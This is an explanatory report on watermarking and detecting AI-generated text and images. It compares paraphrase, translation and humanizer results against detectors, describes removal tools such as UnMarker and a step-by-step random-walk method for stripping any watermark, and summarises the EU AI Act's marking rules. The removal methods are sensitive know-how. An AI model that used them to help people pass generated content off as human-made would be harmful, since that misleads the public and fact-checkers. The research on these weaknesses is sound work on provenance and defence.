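Many of the kept tokens also stop providing evidence of the watermark, because each green list depends on the token before it. A kept token is sure to keep its original colour only if the preceding token also survived. Both survive in 36% of cases, so the expected z-score falls to 2.5. If each list depended on the four preceding tokens, as the scores in SynthID-Text do, only 8% of the tokens would be sure to keep their colour and z would be about 0.5, which could easily be chance. Real rewriters tend to keep whole phrases, so somewhat more of the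 watermark survives.

Rewriting can make a text less predictable, which weakens detectors that score predictability. A classifier may still flag the result if it has learned patterns typical of the rewriter.

The rewriter can also add a watermark. If ChatGPT rewrites an essay by Gemini, it may erase Google's mark and add OpenAI's. Anyone checking the essay would then need OpenAI's detector as well as Google's.

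### Tests on the models and detectors of 2023

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model trained on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL wrote 300-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, and DIPPER rewrote each one once. The table shows the share of texts caught at a 1% false positive rate.

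| Detector | Unaltered | Lightest rewrite | Heaviest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 97.1% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's text classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

According to an automatic measure, 94% of the most heavily paraphrased texts kept their original meaning. Two of the detectors caught little AI-generated text even before paraphrasing, and OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

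Sadasivan and colleagues went further by paraphrasing the same text up to five times. They used 1,000 human passages from news articles and 1,000 machine-written continuations of such articles, each about 300 tokens long.

| Detector | Measure | Unaltered | One rewrite | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | TPR at 1% FPR | 99.3–99.8% | 55–81% | 9.7% |
| DetectGPT | AUROC | 96.5% | 59.8% | 25.2% |
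| OpenAI's trained detector for GPT-2 | TPR at 1% FPR | 100% | 92% | 60% |
| Retrieval | Accuracy | 100% | Nearly 100% | Below 60% |

An AUROC of 25.2% is worse than guessing. It means the detector usually ranked a rewritten machine text as more human than a real human one. The 60% for the trained detector is harder to explain, because in the paper's detailed results for these news texts, the detector still caught 79% even when the rewriter could test ten versions against it.

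Repeated paraphrasing also damaged the texts. Paid raters scored DIPPER's rewrites from 1 to 5 on grammar and on how well they kept the original content, and 89% of the grammar scores and 70% of the content scores were 4 or 5. By the fifth round of paraphrasing, 18% of the content scores were 2, meaning that most of the original information was gone. A spammer might accept that loss, but a student handing in an essay probably would not.

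All of these figures are for text written by old models (GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Meta's OPT models), and much better detectors have since replaced most of the ones tested. Today's chatbots are also better at paraphrasing than DIPPER.

### Whether longer texts restore the evidence

The team behind the green-list watermark replied that rewriting only dilutes it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, argue that a paraphrase almost always reuses some long words and phrases from the original. Its share of green tokens therefore stays slightly above chance, and in a long enough text even a slight excess becomes significant. If unmarked text has a green share of γ and the rewrite has a share of γ(1 + ε), a detector with threshold z needs about

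T = z²(1 − γ) ÷ (γε²)

tokens. In their experiments, a quarter of the vocabulary was green. With a threshold of 4, a rewrite that is 37.5% green needs about 190 tokens, one that is 31% green needs about 830, and one that is 27.5% green needs 4,800.

Fourteen graduate students also rewrote marked texts by hand, with prizes for those who removed the watermark best. On average, the detector needed about 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, to find the watermark in their versions at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. By the formula, those versions must still have been about 32% green. The students removed more of the signal than GPT-3.5 or DIPPER did. After paraphrasing by either model, the AUROC was above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts originally 600 tokens long.

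An essay can easily reach 800 tokens, but a product review or a social media post will not. Paraphrasing can also shorten a text. GPT-3.5, for example, cut 600 tokens to about 300. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still have a poor true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

*VOW* (2026) shows how large that difference can be. It tested its own green-list watermark and several others on answers by a small open chat model. Replacing 30% of the eligible words with synonyms left most schemes with a TPR above 85% on long enough answers. After paraphrasing by GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer OpenAI model, no scheme remained reliable, and the paper's own caught fewer than 10% of the watermarked answers at a 1% FPR. Its TPR was also below 10% after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5, so the newer rewriter does not explain the whole difference from the 2023 results. Another reason may be that chat models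 have fewer acceptable wordings to choose between than the base model used in most of the 2023 experiments. As the calculation above suggests, versions of the scheme that used fewer preceding tokens kept more of their signal.

Other recent results on length are mixed. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* found that paraphrasing by GPT-5-mini and translation into Chinese and back both weakened its watermark, but longer texts recovered some of the signal. In *DHMark* (2026), a watermark survived random edits much better at 1,000 tokens than at 500, but 3,000 tokens brought no further gain. The paper suggests that very long outputs become repetitive, so additional tokens add little evidence. Length cannot help if a rewrite leaves the green share exactly at chance, because the formula then requires an infinite text.

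### Everyday changes and deliberate ones

Most people who reword machine text are not trying to hide anything. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten watermarks against everyday changes and deliberate removal. The table shows the share of watermarked texts detected at a 1% false positive rate when Qwen2.5-14B, an open chat model, wrote conclusions for academic papers. The fixed list keeps the same green tokens throughout a text, and the meaning-based scheme bases its token preferences on the meaning of the preceding text.

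| Change | Green list | SynthID-Text | Gumbel | Fixed list | Meaning-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Contractions | 94% | 94% | 100% | 86% | 58% |
| Synonyms | 89% | 92% | 99% | 98% | 44% |
| Pasted into human text, making up 25% of it | 83% | 83% | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| Pasted into human text, making up 10% of it | 0% | 4% | 86% | 86% | 34% |
| Translated into French and back | 22% | 23% | 67% | 92% | 0% |
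| DIPPER, lighter rewrite | 67% | 65% | 64% | 98% | 40% |
| DIPPER, heavier rewrite | 49% | 50% | 56% | 88% | 30% |

SynthID-Text survived small edits well, but translating the text into French and back weakened the watermark more than a paraphraser built to evade detectors did. Researchers translate the text back so they can test it in the original language. In practice, people need one-way translation, which must erase this kind of watermark almost completely because hardly any of the original tokens remain.

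The fixed list did best because a token's colour does not depend on its neighbours, so reordering does no harm and common words keep their colour when they reappear. But a single list is easier for an outsider to learn, which makes the mark easier to forge or remove. Some of the fixed list's results are odd. For example, it was easier to detect when marked text made up 10% of a document than when it made up 25%, so small differences in the table may be noise.

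*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) also found that a fixed list survives translation. On answers to 100 writing prompts, its average z-score fell from 8.4 to between 6.0 and 6.5 after translation into German, Spanish or French and back. When Pegasus, a paraphrasing model, rewrote the answers, the score fell to 0.9, close to the −0.5 of unmarked text. Pegasus also changed the meaning more, lowering an automatic measure of similarity by about 13%, compared with 4% to 5% for translation.

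*Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (2023) found that polishing a text with GPT-3.5 weakened its watermark more than translating it into another language and back with commercial tools, mainly because GPT-3.5 changed more of the wording. Rijo's article on textGrain, a commercial watermark, reports that detection drops to 17% after a quarter of the words change, which could easily happen when someone revises a draft.

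Deliberate rewriting by a strong model does even more damage. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) note that one rewrite by ChatGPT brought every watermark in the *Watermark under Fire* tests below 30%, so the fixed list's good results against DIPPER don't carry over to better paraphrasers. In their own test of the open-source version of SynthID-Text, 58 of 59 paraphrases of detected texts lost the watermark. But the detector had found the watermark in only 6 of 30 texts before any rewriting, so this is weak evidence about the system Google runs.

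*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a model trained to follow watermarking rules given in its instructions. After three rounds of paraphrasing, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.87, depending on the type of rule. Translation into French and back lowered the AUROC by at most 0.065. The paper reports no TPR at a low FPR for these tests.

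### Watermarks tied to meaning

A watermark attached to a text's meaning can be hard to detect after paraphrasing, even though a paraphrase keeps the meaning. The meaning-based scheme in the table still marks individual tokens, and its detector has to recover the same token preferences from the altered text. Even changing contractions cut its detection rate to 58%.

SemStamp, another watermarking design, marks whole sentences. A model represents the meaning of each sentence as a point in a mathematical space, and the secret key determines which regions of that space are valid. The generator redrafts each sentence until its point falls in a valid region. Rewording a sentence moves its point only slightly, so the point often stays in the same region.

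Suppose a quarter of the space is valid. Ten sentences by a person would all fall in valid regions in about one in a million texts. If paraphrasing moves two of ten marked sentences out, eight remain, and a person's text would have at least eight valid sentences by chance about once in 2,400 texts. But the generator has to write four drafts per sentence on average. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* identifies this extra computation as the drawback of making a mark that survives paraphrase. It also describes a trade-off with resistance to forgery, because a mark that survives more changes also survives a forger's changes.

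These schemes also need texts with many sentences and real freedom in what to say. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that SemStamp performs poorly on tasks such as translation, even without paraphrasing, because the source text largely fixes the meaning of each sentence. The paper's own method spreads similar sentences across different regions, which makes translations easier to watermark but could let a strong paraphraser move a sentence into another region.

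### Searching the provider's records

Krishna and colleagues proposed retrieval as a defence against their own paraphraser. Their detector searches the provider's database of its model's outputs and flags a text if its similarity to the closest match is above a threshold. Sadasivan and colleagues' limit on detectors does not apply here, because the detector uses the stored outputs as well as the text's wording, and those outputs would be stored even if the model wrote exactly like a person.

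With 15 million stored texts and a 1% false positive rate, retrieval found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of old books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. Searching for shared words worked better than comparing meanings, so the method relies partly on distinctive words that the paraphraser kept. It also needs passages of about 50 tokens, and at 20 tokens it found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases.

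A larger database contains more accidental near-matches, so the threshold for a match has to be stricter. The detection rate for Wikipedia-style texts had been 90.0% with one million stored texts. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT was producing about two billion responses a month, more than 100 times their largest database. Storing those responses would take only about 5 terabytes a month, but nobody outside the AI companies can test retrieval at that scale.

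The main drawback of retrieval is the loss of privacy for everyone whose outputs are stored. It also can't cover open models that people run on their own computers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that retrieval matched or beat watermarking on paraphrased texts but did worse when someone had pasted a short machine passage into a longer human document, because the whole document no longer resembled the stored text.

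Ordinary use of a chatbot could also lead to false accusations. If a student asks a chatbot to reword an essay, the provider stores the reworded version, and the student's original then closely matches a text in the database. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that someone could do this deliberately to make human work look machine-written.

### Why trained detectors often recognise the rewriter

Paraphrasing has a less consistent effect on classifiers. Most rewriting tools are language models, many with the same kind of assistant training as the chatbot that wrote the original, so the rewritten text may still look machine-made. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) notes that some detectors pick up marks specific to the paraphraser.

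Sadasivan and colleagues' results on text by Meta's Llama-2-13B fit this explanation. After five rewrites, a detector that scored predictability caught 48% of the texts, down from 99%. The trained classifier MAGE caught only 46% before the rewrites and 42% after them.

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had Mistral-7B, an open model, rewrite machine-generated texts three times to sound more human, and their classifier still flagged 95% of them. Only 2% escaped detection after translation through French and German and back into English. They attribute this to vocabulary, because the rewrites repeated verbs less often than the originals, which already repeated them less than human texts did. But the rewrites averaged 18 verbs and the originals 50, and shorter texts naturally repeat fewer verbs.

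Their classifier also flagged 76% of human scientific abstracts at its default threshold. At a threshold strict enough to flag none of them, it caught only 1.2% of machine texts. Much of its apparent resistance to rewriting may come from its tendency to flag formal prose.

Training a classifier on rewritten examples helps only to a degree. Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, trained one on texts altered in many ways. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 48.8% of machine texts whose sentences had been paraphrased or otherwise changed. A second version, which also measured how much a text changed when software cleaned it up into a standard form, caught 82.6%. The test set contained only about 109 different human articles, so both figures depend heavily on how one or two of those articles scored.

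According to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), plain paraphrasing can make a text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to flag, while paraphrasing guided by a detector's responses evades even robust detectors. A person who casually asks a chatbot to reword a text may therefore be more likely to be flagged than someone using a tool designed for evasion. Pangram also tends to flag human abstracts that Gemini has polished, for the same reason, since it detects the model that last worked on the wording.

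Commercial rewriting tools can defeat detectors that do very well on unaltered text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified 200 human texts and every text in a sample from three recent models. Karr and colleagues ran abstracts through version 11 of Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer. Pangram then gave the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 average scores of only 0.03 to 0.04, where 1 means AI-generated. Pangram did much better against StealthGPT in Jabarian and Imas's tests, so a detector's success against one humanizer is a poor guide to its success against another.

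Checking one detector's verdict against another's is not much help once a text has been through a humanizer. Pangram and GPTZero ranked the 2023 to 2025 abstracts similarly before humanizing, with a correlation of 0.74, but afterwards the correlation was 0.19.

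## Watermarks in images and whether any watermark can last

Image watermarks survive ordinary use much better than text watermarks, even when people crop, compress or screenshot a picture. They do less well against software built to remove them, and a theorem from 2023 implies that a patient enough attacker can remove any watermark, in text or in images.

### Marking the finished picture

Google's image watermark, which Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe in *SynthID-Image*, changes a picture after the generator has finished it. One neural network, the encoder, takes the picture and returns a nearly identical copy that carries the mark. Another, the decoder, takes any picture and scores how likely it is to be marked. Google trains the two together:

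1. The encoder marks a picture.
2. The training software alters the marked picture, and an unmarked one, in a random way such as cropping or compression.
3. The decoder scores both.
4. The software adjusts the networks so that the decoder makes fewer mistakes, while the marked copy stays within a set visual distance of the original.

If x is a picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ a random alteration, training tries to minimise

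average error of g on τ(f(x)) + average error of g on τ(x), with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where d measures how different two pictures look. A larger ε makes the mark easier to read and also easier to see.

Nobody decides in advance what the mark looks like, because the networks find a pattern that works. This makes the false positive rate harder to know. The maker of a text watermark can calculate it, but Google has to measure it on a collection of n unmarked pictures, by comparing a new picture's score with theirs:

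p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1).

With 999 pictures, the p-value cannot fall below 0.001. To guarantee a false positive rate of one in a million, Google needs about a million pictures, and the guarantee holds only if the pictures people check later resemble those.

Marking the finished picture suits a company with many generators, because one detector works for all of them. Gowal and colleagues report that Google has marked over ten billion images and video frames this way. The mark can also carry a message, such as which model made the picture. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, hides 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture.

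The disadvantage is that the encoder has to change the picture. Google therefore had people look for visible flaws in 1,000 generated images, with and without marks, and collected 10,000 ratings for each of eight watermarking systems. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws and StegaStamp, an older research system, added the most. Automatic quality measures were a poor guide, since two systems that scored well on them got poor ratings from people. Flat graphics have little room for an invisible mark, so Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving nearly uniform images unmarked.

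### Marking the starting noise

Tree-Ring, a watermark for diffusion models, puts a ring-shaped pattern into the frequencies of the noise that the model starts from. The model then turns the noise into a picture as usual. Li and colleagues explain that a detector checks a picture by running the generation backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looking for the ring. Rotating a picture also rotates its frequencies, but a ring looks the same after rotation.

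The starting noise influences the layout of the whole picture, so a watermark in that noise becomes part of the picture's broad structure. Researchers call such watermarks semantic, and for a while many thought nobody could remove them without spoiling the picture.

With a ring in the noise, the model no longer starts from truly random numbers. Gunn, Zhao and Song designed a watermark that avoids this by using a pseudorandom code. The secret key sets the sign of each value in the starting grid, positive or negative, in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. The code has enough redundancy for a detector to recognise it even if many of the recovered signs are wrong.

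The size of the grid helps detection. Stable Diffusion's starting grid for a 512-by-512 picture has 16,384 values. If a detector knows the exact pattern of signs, and damage to the picture leaves only 55% of them right, where chance would give 50%, the z-score is still 12.8. A 200-token text with 55% green tokens has a z-score of only 1.4.

Marking the noise can provably leave image quality unchanged, but Gowal and colleagues point out that it can make a model's pictures less varied, which is very hard to test for. It also ties the watermark to one generator. Detecting the watermark requires running the generation backwards, which is slow. Speed matters because Google expects detectors to run far more often than encoders, since social networks and search engines may eventually check most of the pictures they handle.

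### What survives ordinary handling

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O by marking 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applying 30 common alterations. The table shows the share of marked pictures that each detector identified, with thresholds set for an average FPR of 0.1% across the harshest alterations.

| Alteration | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything | VideoSeal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
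|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.98% | 100% |
| All 30, at random strength | 99.98% | 91% | 89% | 72% |
| Loss of quality, such as compression, at its harshest | 99.99% | 99.4% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Spatial changes, such as cropping and rotation, at their harshest | 99.97% | 76% | 52% | 16% |
| Combinations, at their harshest | 98% | 56% | 31% | 27% |

Compression is a nearly solved problem, and the systems differ mainly on changes that move pixels. The comparison favours Google, which chose and tuned the list of alterations. Gowal and colleagues note that earlier researchers often overlooked simple changes such as small rotations and mirroring, so it isn't surprising that the earlier systems fail on them. Even so, SynthID-O's results are very good. The hidden message is more fragile than the mark itself. After the harshest combinations of alterations, the decoder read 89% of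 the message's 136 bits correctly.

The results for combinations are probably the best guide to how well the mark survives a screenshot. In the summer of 2026, a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X, and the fact-checking site Snopes found Google's mark in it. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the mark had survived screenshots across platforms.

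Text watermarks do much worse in everyday use, as the translation tests showed.

### When the detector flags real photographs

Google opened its detector to everyone on 7 October 2026. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), the announcement, described a website that checks for content made with Google's AI or tools from industry partners. Two weeks later Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

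The cause is uncertain. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the flags if the detector works as well as SynthID-O did in Google's tests. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone would have to check about 5,000 real photographs to expect five false flags. The flags may have been correct because someone had retouched the photographs with a Google tool before the politicians posted them, but Google would then have had less reason to change its detector.

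Most likely, the detector's threshold was wrong for photographs like these. A trained decoder's error rate is reliable only for pictures similar to those Google tested it on, and photographs posted by politicians may have passed through phone software, editing programs and several rounds of compression. The site also looks for partners' marks, and each additional check can add false positives. An update would be consistent with either problem, since a company can change its decoder at any time.

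The Gemini chatbot can also check for the mark, but Lead Stories (2026), another fact-checking site, found that its answer about one file could depend on the file it had checked before. In one case, Gemini missed the mark in a video because the user had first uploaded an image without one. Several Lead Stories staff members reproduced the problem with different images and videos. The site suspected that the cause was how Google had connected the detector to the chatbot.

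BriefTea's *Real or AI?* reports that Google receives a million verification requests a day, so even a small error rate matters. If every request were for an unmarked image, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false flags a day. A text detector can also produce false flags if its threshold is badly set. Tamim and Khan ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on 184 paraphrased texts that had never carried a watermark, and it flagged 10 of them.

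Journalists can reduce the risk by looking for other evidence. In January 2026, a check with Gemini indicated that a picture the White House had posted of a woman's arrest was likely generated or altered with Google's AI. The Intercept (2026) also had confirmation from Google, and the woman's lawyer, who was at the scene, said she had not been crying.

### How well removal works

Many image watermarks don't survive regeneration, which usually means adding noise to a picture and having a diffusion model remove it. Zhao and colleagues proved in 2023 that this kind of removal works, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues note in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that the proof covers only marks that make a limited change to a finished picture.

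How limited the change is matters a great deal. Suppose that a mark shifts each of the 786,432 colour values in a 512-by-512 picture by two levels out of 255, and that someone adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ to every value. For a detector that knows the original picture and the exact mark, the total variation distance between the marked and unmarked versions is

TV = 2Φ(D ÷ 2σ) − 1,

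where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and D is the total size of the mark, 2 × √786,432, or about 1,770. Lowering TV to 0.5 would take a σ of about 1,300 levels, which would obliterate the picture. Noise alone therefore can't guarantee the removal of a mark this strong. Regeneration succeeds with much less noise, probably because it also discards fine detail when it compresses the picture, and because real detectors use only part of the available signal.

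Google says it made SynthID resist weak forms of regeneration, but stronger tools exist. Kassis and Hengartner (2024) introduced one called UnMarker, which alters a picture's frequencies and needs no access to the detector or knowledge of the watermark. According to *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), it changes individual pixels when the mark is in the fine detail, and smoothly shifts groups of neighbouring pixels when the mark is in the broad structure. Kassis and Hengartner report that it lowered the best detection rate for semantic watermarks to 43%.

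Their university, the University of Waterloo, made a wider claim in *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, saying that UnMarker worked more than half the time on different systems, including SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. Because that figure covers several systems, it gives little idea of how well SynthID resisted UnMarker.

*MarkNull* (2026) tested removal methods on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator, and UnMarker and two other methods removed SynthID from all 20. With so few pictures, the true success rate could be as low as 86%. The tests also used Gemini as the detector, and Lead Stories found that Gemini sometimes misses marks that are present. UnMarker can clearly defeat SynthID in many cases, but its true success rate may be below 100%.

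Removing a watermark takes computing time and lowers image quality. *DeMark* (2026) reports that UnMarker takes up to five minutes per image and causes noticeable damage. *DeMark* proposes a competing method, so there was an incentive to stress these drawbacks.

General image models may make specialised watermark removers unnecessary. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) tested removal of Tree-Ring watermarks. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 56% of pictures reworked by OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 18% after UnMarker, a specialised remover, and a 10% crop. Without cropping, GPT-4o removed the mark more effectively than the version of UnMarker that changed the pictures least. The paper suggests that cropping helps because Tree-Ring's mark is spread unevenly.

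Open models have an additional weakness because users control the generator. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes how researchers retrained a generator to overwrite the original mark with a new one. It also describes a way to remove marks from the starting noise with a different model from the one that made the picture.

*Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* proposes putting one mark in the fine detail and another in the broad structure, so that UnMarker would have to damage both. Google can limit how many pictures a person may check, and it can retrain its decoder against new attacks. But it can't strengthen the marks on pictures already in circulation, so if someone finds a weakness in an old encoder, every picture it marked has that weakness.

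### The theorem against strong watermarks

Zhang and colleagues ask whether better engineering could ever win this contest. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark resists only specified changes, such as copying or a limited number of edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under these assumptions:

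- **Few false positives.** For any possible output, only a small share of secret keys would make the detector flag it.
- **A judge of quality.** The attacker can tell whether one output is at least as good an answer to the prompt as another.
- **Random changes.** The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality.
- **Connected outputs.** A long enough series of such changes can lead from any good output to any other, and eventually forgets where it started.

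The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works. The argument goes as follows:

1. Start with a marked output and note its quality.
2. Make a small random change.
3. Keep the new version if it is at least as good as the original, and otherwise go back and try another change.
4. Repeat until the current version no longer depends on the starting point.
5. The result is now a random choice among the good outputs, made without any reference to the key. The detector can flag it only as often as it flags unmarked work.

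Mathematicians call steps 2 to 4 a random walk. Its mixing time is the number of quality-preserving changes it takes until the result barely depends on the starting point. If half of the changes preserve quality, the attacker needs to try about twice as many changes as the mixing time.

Consider a 200-token text with a fixed green list, in which 140 tokens are green and z is 5.7. Suppose that each accepted change replaces one random token with another that is equally likely to be green or red. Every change removes, on average, one two-hundredth of the remaining excess of green tokens, so after t changes

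z ≈ 5.7 × e^(−t/200).

Bringing z below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% FPR, takes about 250 accepted changes. Doubling the length of the text would raise the starting z and the number of changes needed, but it would not stop the process.

In the simplest version of the theorem, an attacker facing a watermark with a 10% false positive rate succeeds about 45% of the time. This is half of the best possible rate, 90%, because the proof assumes the walk works only for outputs of at least median quality, which the marked output is about half the time. If the walk also works for weaker outputs, the success rate approaches 90%.

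### Tests in text and images

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 200-token news articles written by Llama 2. A smaller model, T5, replaced short stretches of the text, and software trained to predict human preferences judged whether the new version was good enough. GPT-3.5 then checked for obvious errors.

The image experiments used two versions of the generator Stable Diffusion XL. An older and somewhat weaker version of Stable Diffusion redrew small random squares of the images, and another preference model judged the results. The process stopped after 100 accepted changes.

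The p-value in the table is the chance that an unmarked item would match the watermark at least as well as the one tested. GPT-4, which was not used to remove the watermarks, then compared the versions before and after removal. A score of −1 would mean it always strongly preferred the original, and 0 would mean it had no overall preference.

| Watermark | Medium | Average p-value before | Average p-value after | GPT-4's preference |
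|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Text | 0.002 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Fixed green list | Text | Below 0.000001 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| Scheme that keeps the model's probabilities | Text | Below 0.0002 | 0.31 | −0.07 |
| Stable Signature | Images | 0.000006 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Invisible Watermark, Stable Diffusion's default | Images | 0.00002 | 0.21 | −0.14 |

The losses in quality are small, though the quality scores for text cover only successful removals. The attack relied heavily on the model that judged quality. When T5 wrote 40 articles on its own, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama 2's version every time. Unaltered articles became easier to detect as they got longer, but the detection scores of altered ones levelled off.

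The image results are less convincing. Zhang and colleagues call them preliminary, because the model that redrew the squares was not much weaker than the models that made the pictures. They also did not test any of the semantic watermarks that were supposed to be hardest to remove.

### Objections to the theorem

The theorem expresses the attacker's work in multiples of the mixing time but doesn't specify how long that is. If groups of good outputs are separated by bad ones, small changes can't get from one group to another. Zhang and colleagues reply that a watermark needs many acceptable outputs to choose from, so wherever watermarking is possible, an attacker should also be able to move between good outputs. This seems right for an essay, where almost any sentence can be reworded. It's less obvious that a random walk can reach every good picture of a scene in a practical number of steps.

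The attack may also change the content, because the theorem guarantees only an output of equal quality. An essay could become a completely different one that would earn the same grade. A student could accept that, but someone spreading a fake photograph usually wants to keep that particular photograph, with the same face and expression. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark may survive if the attacker has to stay within a fixed distance of the original. The theorem therefore leaves more hope for watermarks in images, where people more often need to keep the original almost unchanged.

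The assumption about false positives doesn't fit some image watermarks well. Zhang and colleagues average the false positive rate over random keys, but a trained decoder is fixed once training ends and may always flag certain photographs. Their proof covers such a system only if retraining would usually produce a decoder that doesn't flag those photographs.

The proof also says nothing about trace-based detectors, which don't rely on a secret key and may recognise the model that made the changes.

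Zhang and colleagues respond to these objections by arguing that attacks will get easier over time. In 2023, only language models could judge quality from a simple request, but now many chatbots can also compare pictures. Models that follow detailed instructions better also give users more control over the output. Zhang and colleagues imagine a prompt with so many conditions that only one good answer satisfies them all, which would leave no choice of good answers in which to hide a watermark.

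### What removal costs in each medium

The theorem applies to both text and images, so image watermarks aren't permanently protected either. But images start with a larger margin than text, and removing their watermarks usually takes more work.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A chatbot or free paraphrasing software | Specialised software or a general image model |
| Effort | One request | Up to five minutes of computing per picture with UnMarker, or one request to an image model |
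| Marks that remain | 1 of 59 for SynthID-Text | 0 of 20 for SynthID, 18% for Tree-Ring after UnMarker and cropping, 56% after GPT-4o |
| Loss of quality | The meaning usually survives | Noticeable with UnMarker, according to *DeMark* |
| Removal by accident | Common, through translation and rewording | Rare, with 99.98% of SynthID-O marks surviving ordinary changes |

Five minutes of computing won't stop someone who wants to pass off one fake photograph as real. Doing the same for 1,000 pictures takes more than 80 hours, although an attacker can split the work across several machines. Rewording 1,000 short texts takes much less computing and no special skill.

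The last row probably matters most, because most people who share a generated picture never try to remove its mark. The difference between text and images may shrink as people use image models to retouch their pictures. A model that redraws a whole photograph to brighten the sky may erase the original mark and add its own company's mark.

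## Which systems mark their output and what the law asks of each medium

Marks can identify AI-generated content only if the company behind the generator adds them. European law has required companies to add these marks since August 2026, and the largest ones have begun to comply, more fully for images than for text.

### How signed metadata works

C2PA, the main standard for signed metadata, is short for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. OpenAI's help page gives the tool that made a file and the time of creation as typical contents of its record. The software adds the record in four steps:

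1. It writes down what it did to the file and when.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that comes out completely different if even one pixel changes.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a private key that only the company holds.
4. It attaches the result to the file, along with a certificate that identifies the company.

A checking program recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one, then uses the company's public key to test the signature. If someone has altered the picture or moved the record to another picture, the hashes don't match. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed record, which builds a history of the file.

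Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, so false positives from chance practically don't occur. Watermark detectors do produce false positives, because some human work will score above their threshold.

The record is easy to lose, though. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads and downloads, file format changes, resizing and screenshots as causes. A screenshot is a new file that never had a record, so the checking program finds nothing wrong with it. Pasted text has no file to hold a record.

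A valid record can also mislead. Anthropic points out that people use Claude to convert files, and that the result can carry Claude's mark even if the content came from elsewhere. If a photographer has Claude convert a genuine photograph, the new file's record could name an AI company. The record would be accurate, but a hurried picture editor might take it to mean that the photograph was AI-generated.

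### What European law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and able to work with other companies' systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The law also makes allowance for the limits of each type of content, so it allows weaker marks on text.

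The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's page on its Code of Practice. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Hamamoto, 2026, *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*).

The Commission published its voluntary Code on 10 June 2026, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was still not on the list in late September, but the law also applies to companies that don't sign.

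The European Commission's Code sets these requirements for signatories:

| | Images | Text in a file, such as a PDF | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Required | Required | Not possible |
| Watermark | Required | Required unless very short | Required above 200 tokens |
| Watermark detector | Open to the public if the public may see the images | Open to the public if the public may see the files | May be limited to verified experts |

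The Code requires two layers on the grounds that no single method is good enough for content that people can share online. Metadata can carry more information than a watermark but is easier to separate from the content. Free-form text has to rely on the watermark alone, although watermarks are weakest in text.

The duty to watermark text begins at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, so most social media posts and product reviews are exempt. A bot network could post 50-word comments written by a fully compliant chatbot without any of them carrying a mark. The Code acknowledges that watermarks may be less reliable on texts only slightly longer than 200 tokens. At 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector misses about one in five unedited texts.

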